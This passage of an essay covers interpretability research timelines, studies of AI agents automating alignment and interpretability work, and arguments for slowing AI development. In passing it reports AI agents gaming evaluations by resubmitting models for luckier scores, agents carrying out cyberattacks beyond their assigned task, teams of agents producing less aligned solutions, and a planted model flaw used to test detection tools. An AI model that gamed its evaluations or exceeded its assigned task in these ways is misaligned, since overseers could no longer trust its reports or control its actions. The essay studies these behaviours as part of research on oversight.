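In April 2025, a month after the attribution graphs were published, Amodei thought that the results on circuits had "opened up many directions in parallel". He bet strongly that, if the field stayed on its current trajectory, it would have a "sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI" within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic's separate goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

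The goal is less demanding than the bet, since it doesn't mention very advanced AI, but its deadline is at least three years earlier. His evidence that such a tool was possible included an exercise in which one team at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

Amodei urged people to join the field, but he did not think that more researchers would be enough. He also wanted export controls on chips to give the United States a lead, part of which it could use to work on interpretability. He wrote that a lead of one or two years could decide whether an interpretability tool essentially works by the time AI becomes transformative. This argument only makes sense if part of the remaining work takes time that more staff can't save.

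Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly whether it expects to meet the 2027 goal. On its research page, it describes shifting its emphasis from mapping the mechanisms inside models to applying its methods to real ones. It says it can now describe some of a model's inner workings in plain language, which makes unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect, but this is a much weaker claim than being able to detect most problems reliably.

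Outside opinion in late 2026 was cautious. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November survey by researchers at Oxford, Tel Aviv and many other places, warns that models' abilities are growing faster than people's understanding of how they work. It says it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the important failures that behavioural tests miss. It also lists false confidence from partial understanding as a risk of interpretability research.

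On this evidence, Anthropic will probably miss the goal. Its researchers said in 2025 that their graphs would quite likely have overlooked a hidden objective if they hadn't already known about it, and its newer lens accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in a model's activations. The company may have better tools than it has published. Even so, nobody has the representative sample of models' real problems needed to show that a tool detects "most" of them.

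### What AI researchers do well

All of this assumes human researchers. A late push might instead run thousands of AI agents. Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested such agents on very different kinds of work.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten known faults in language models to correct, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and posted the results for the others to see. Each trial could use about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, and the search ran for up to 48 hours.

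A trial's result on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, which stopped them from neglecting any one benchmark. A method that closes half the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 50 percent. One that closes 90 percent of the gap on two of them and none of it on the third scores zero, though its ordinary average would be 60 percent.

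The top method for each of the ten faults also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each designing methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human one for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

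Chen and colleagues also compared 30 new runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own starting point. The human ideas made no difference. So the agents needed no help choosing a method, but people had already chosen the question by deciding which faults mattered and selecting benchmarks to measure them. Chen and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to open-ended research whose results are hard to judge.

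Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested research of that harder kind in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about models for tables of data. They gave each question to Claude Opus 4.8 with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

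The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues polled beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. Both papers were still clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6.

The failures came from poor judgement. The agents started with hypotheses much like those of the original researchers but abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model-use budget unspent. They also asked other AI systems to review their work. The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the work. A second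 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way on one of the papers.

The test shows that carrying out experiments and deciding what they mean are separate abilities, and that the agents were much better at carrying them out. But two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. The result may also date quickly, since Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models. It doesn't show whether agents can choose a good question, because people supplied the questions here too.

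The work on SAEs shows why the second ability matters. Sharkey's first results on a language model were discouraging, and success took another nine months of trial and error. A researcher who dropped hypotheses as quickly as these agents do would probably have given up on SAEs.

Interpretability also lacks the kind of score that Chen's agents raised, because each of the field's several measures has misled people. If agents in 2023 had tried to raise the score for automated descriptions before somebody noticed its flaw, they might have filled their dictionaries with features that respond to single words, because those scored well even in a model with shuffled weights.

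### AI agents on interpretability itself

Several projects in 2026 used agents to do interpretability research. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that explains known features and looks for new ones. In *Mechanist* (2026), a person supplies a topic, and a group of agents forms hypotheses, tests them with a library of 32 interpretability methods, checks the evidence and records open questions for the next round. People had already invented these methods, so the system automates the use of concepts more than their invention.

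The clearest measurements come from *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well agents use a finished dictionary. In each of 20 tasks, the agent received a concept, such as text in Portuguese, and had to find the best feature for it among the 131,072 in one of DeepMind's SAEs. The agent wrote its own test sentences, saw which features they activated, and submitted one feature. Tan and colleagues compared its choice with a feature experts had selected.

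The best agent, Kimi K3, scored 65.8 overall against 85.6 for the experts' features. The agents came close to the experts at finding features that fire on the right text, where the best score was 92.9 and the experts' was 98.9. They did much worse at finding features that push the model towards the concept when a researcher activates them, with a best score of 31.5 against the experts' 57.8. The agents often designed sensible comparisons and then misread the results, a smaller version of what Kirgis's group saw. Tan and colleagues found that agents' scores rose with their general ability, so this gap may narrow as models improve.

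Agreement with human experts is an unreliable standard. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) had an agent repeat six published circuit analyses. The agent's explanations appeared to match the human researchers', but closer study showed that this agreement hid serious evaluation problems. The right answer in this field is often unknown. A published analysis may also be in an agent's training data, which is why Kirgis's group used unpublished papers.

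These agents would have saved much labour between 2020 and 2025. They could have sorted the neurons of InceptionV1, looked for induction heads in dozens of models and labelled features. People could also have divided this work among themselves. None of the agents has yet done anything like inventing the transformer framework or noticing that a model can represent more features than it has neurons.

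### More workers and faster ones

If the agents become as good as human researchers and a company can run a million of them, the ceiling Trammell describes on how many researchers a field can use at once could matter more than how many it has. He believes that a lack of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past, so economists could ignore the ceiling. Automation would also raise the ceiling, perhaps in one large jump, because new agents don't need years of education, they can share code and records immediately, and software that coordinates teams of agents already exists. Raising it further requires research that has its own serial steps.

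In Chen's experiment, when the agents working on sycophancy could no longer read each other's results, the improvement they achieved fell from 23.3 to 17.1 percent of what was possible. This is some evidence that agents gain from building on each other's work, though it rests on one run with sharing and one without. The agents also thought alike, with 98 percent of their methods for sycophancy using the same basic approach. This did little harm when the target was clear. Such similarity could do much more harm when nobody knows where to look, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he expects that developers will be able to make future agents more varied than human teams.

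A faster or wiser researcher helps differently from an extra one. A project might have ten rounds, each depending on the result of the last. Each round would take ten days of thinking and programming and five days of running an experiment.

| Change | Total time |
|---|---|
| None | 10 × (10 + 5) = 150 days |
| Ten times as many researchers, with nothing in a round to share out | 150 days |
| Researchers who think and program ten times as fast | 10 × (1 + 5) = 60 days |
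| Better judgement, so that five rounds are enough | 5 × (10 + 5) = 75 days |
| Both faster thinking and better judgement | 5 × (1 + 5) = 30 days |

The ten experiments take 50 days, and faster thinking can't reduce the total below that. Only faster chips, shorter experiments or fewer rounds could. But greater speed and better judgement can both reduce serial time, while extra workers can't. Trammell allows for gains in judgement, noting that AI researchers might develop better taste in research much more quickly than people do.

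Many interpretability experiments are short, which is probably the strongest argument for a late push. The toy models had a few thousand weights, and Cunningham's team could train an SAE in less than an hour. Most of the serial time went into working out what to try and what the results meant. AI systems that could do this well and quickly might compress years of that work into months. Training runs on commercial models take days or weeks, and AI systems would shorten those less.

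The agents are currently fast enough. Kirgis's agents rushed, and would have done better to use more of the time they had. Chen and colleagues expect their approach to slow down as the faults become harder. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and each test for it would then take days too.

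People would still have to decide whether to believe the results. Chen and colleagues caught agents breaking the rules in 39 of 1,601 trials, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Researchers report on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. These findings are especially awkward for interpretability, whose purpose is to check AI systems without having to trust them. If people review the important findings themselves, their reading time adds to the serial time. A trained person needed one or two hours to understand a single attribution graph in 2025.

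The order of events also matters. One reader of Soares hoped that each generation of AI would be safe enough to help make the next one safe before anybody builds it. Chen and colleagues tried this on a small scale by having Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 brought the model's score in a behavioural audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version. The audit covered only the ten known faults. For this approach to work in interpretability, AI would have to be able to form new concepts before it becomes dangerous, and stay in that state long enough to finish the work.

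### Buying time directly

Slowing AI development adds serial time even if none of this works. Amodei proposed his slowdown in September 2026 "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". According to The Indian Express, his two reasons were AI's growing part in building its successors and an incident in which AI agents carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task. He wanted companies to take enough time over safety and let outside evaluators confirm that they had, and he wanted companies and then governments to agree on limits. He did not ask companies to stop training models.

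A delay helps every kind of research that continues during it. In Soares's toy model, only a delay can rescue a field whose deadline has moved to year 24. An extra year also gives newcomers time to learn and critics time to discover that a popular method is wrong. A delay does little harm to interpretability as long as researchers keep their access to models and computing power, because they are far from understanding the models they already have.

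It took roughly two years to get from the theory of superposition to SAEs on commercial models, and somewhat less to get from the first successful SAEs to attribution graphs. A two-year delay like the one Amodei has in mind could therefore be decisive if interpretability needs one more advance of that size, but it would be much too short if the field has to replace its basic concepts several times. It would also move the earliest dates in his 2025 forecasts for extremely capable AI only to 2028 or 2029, still before 2030, the early end of the five to ten years in his bet. For the delay to be enough, research would also have to speed up, or AI would have to arrive later than he feared.

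Lifland wants a slowdown of many years, but points out that the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China and would lose its lead if it slowed down alone for that long. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without falling behind. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.
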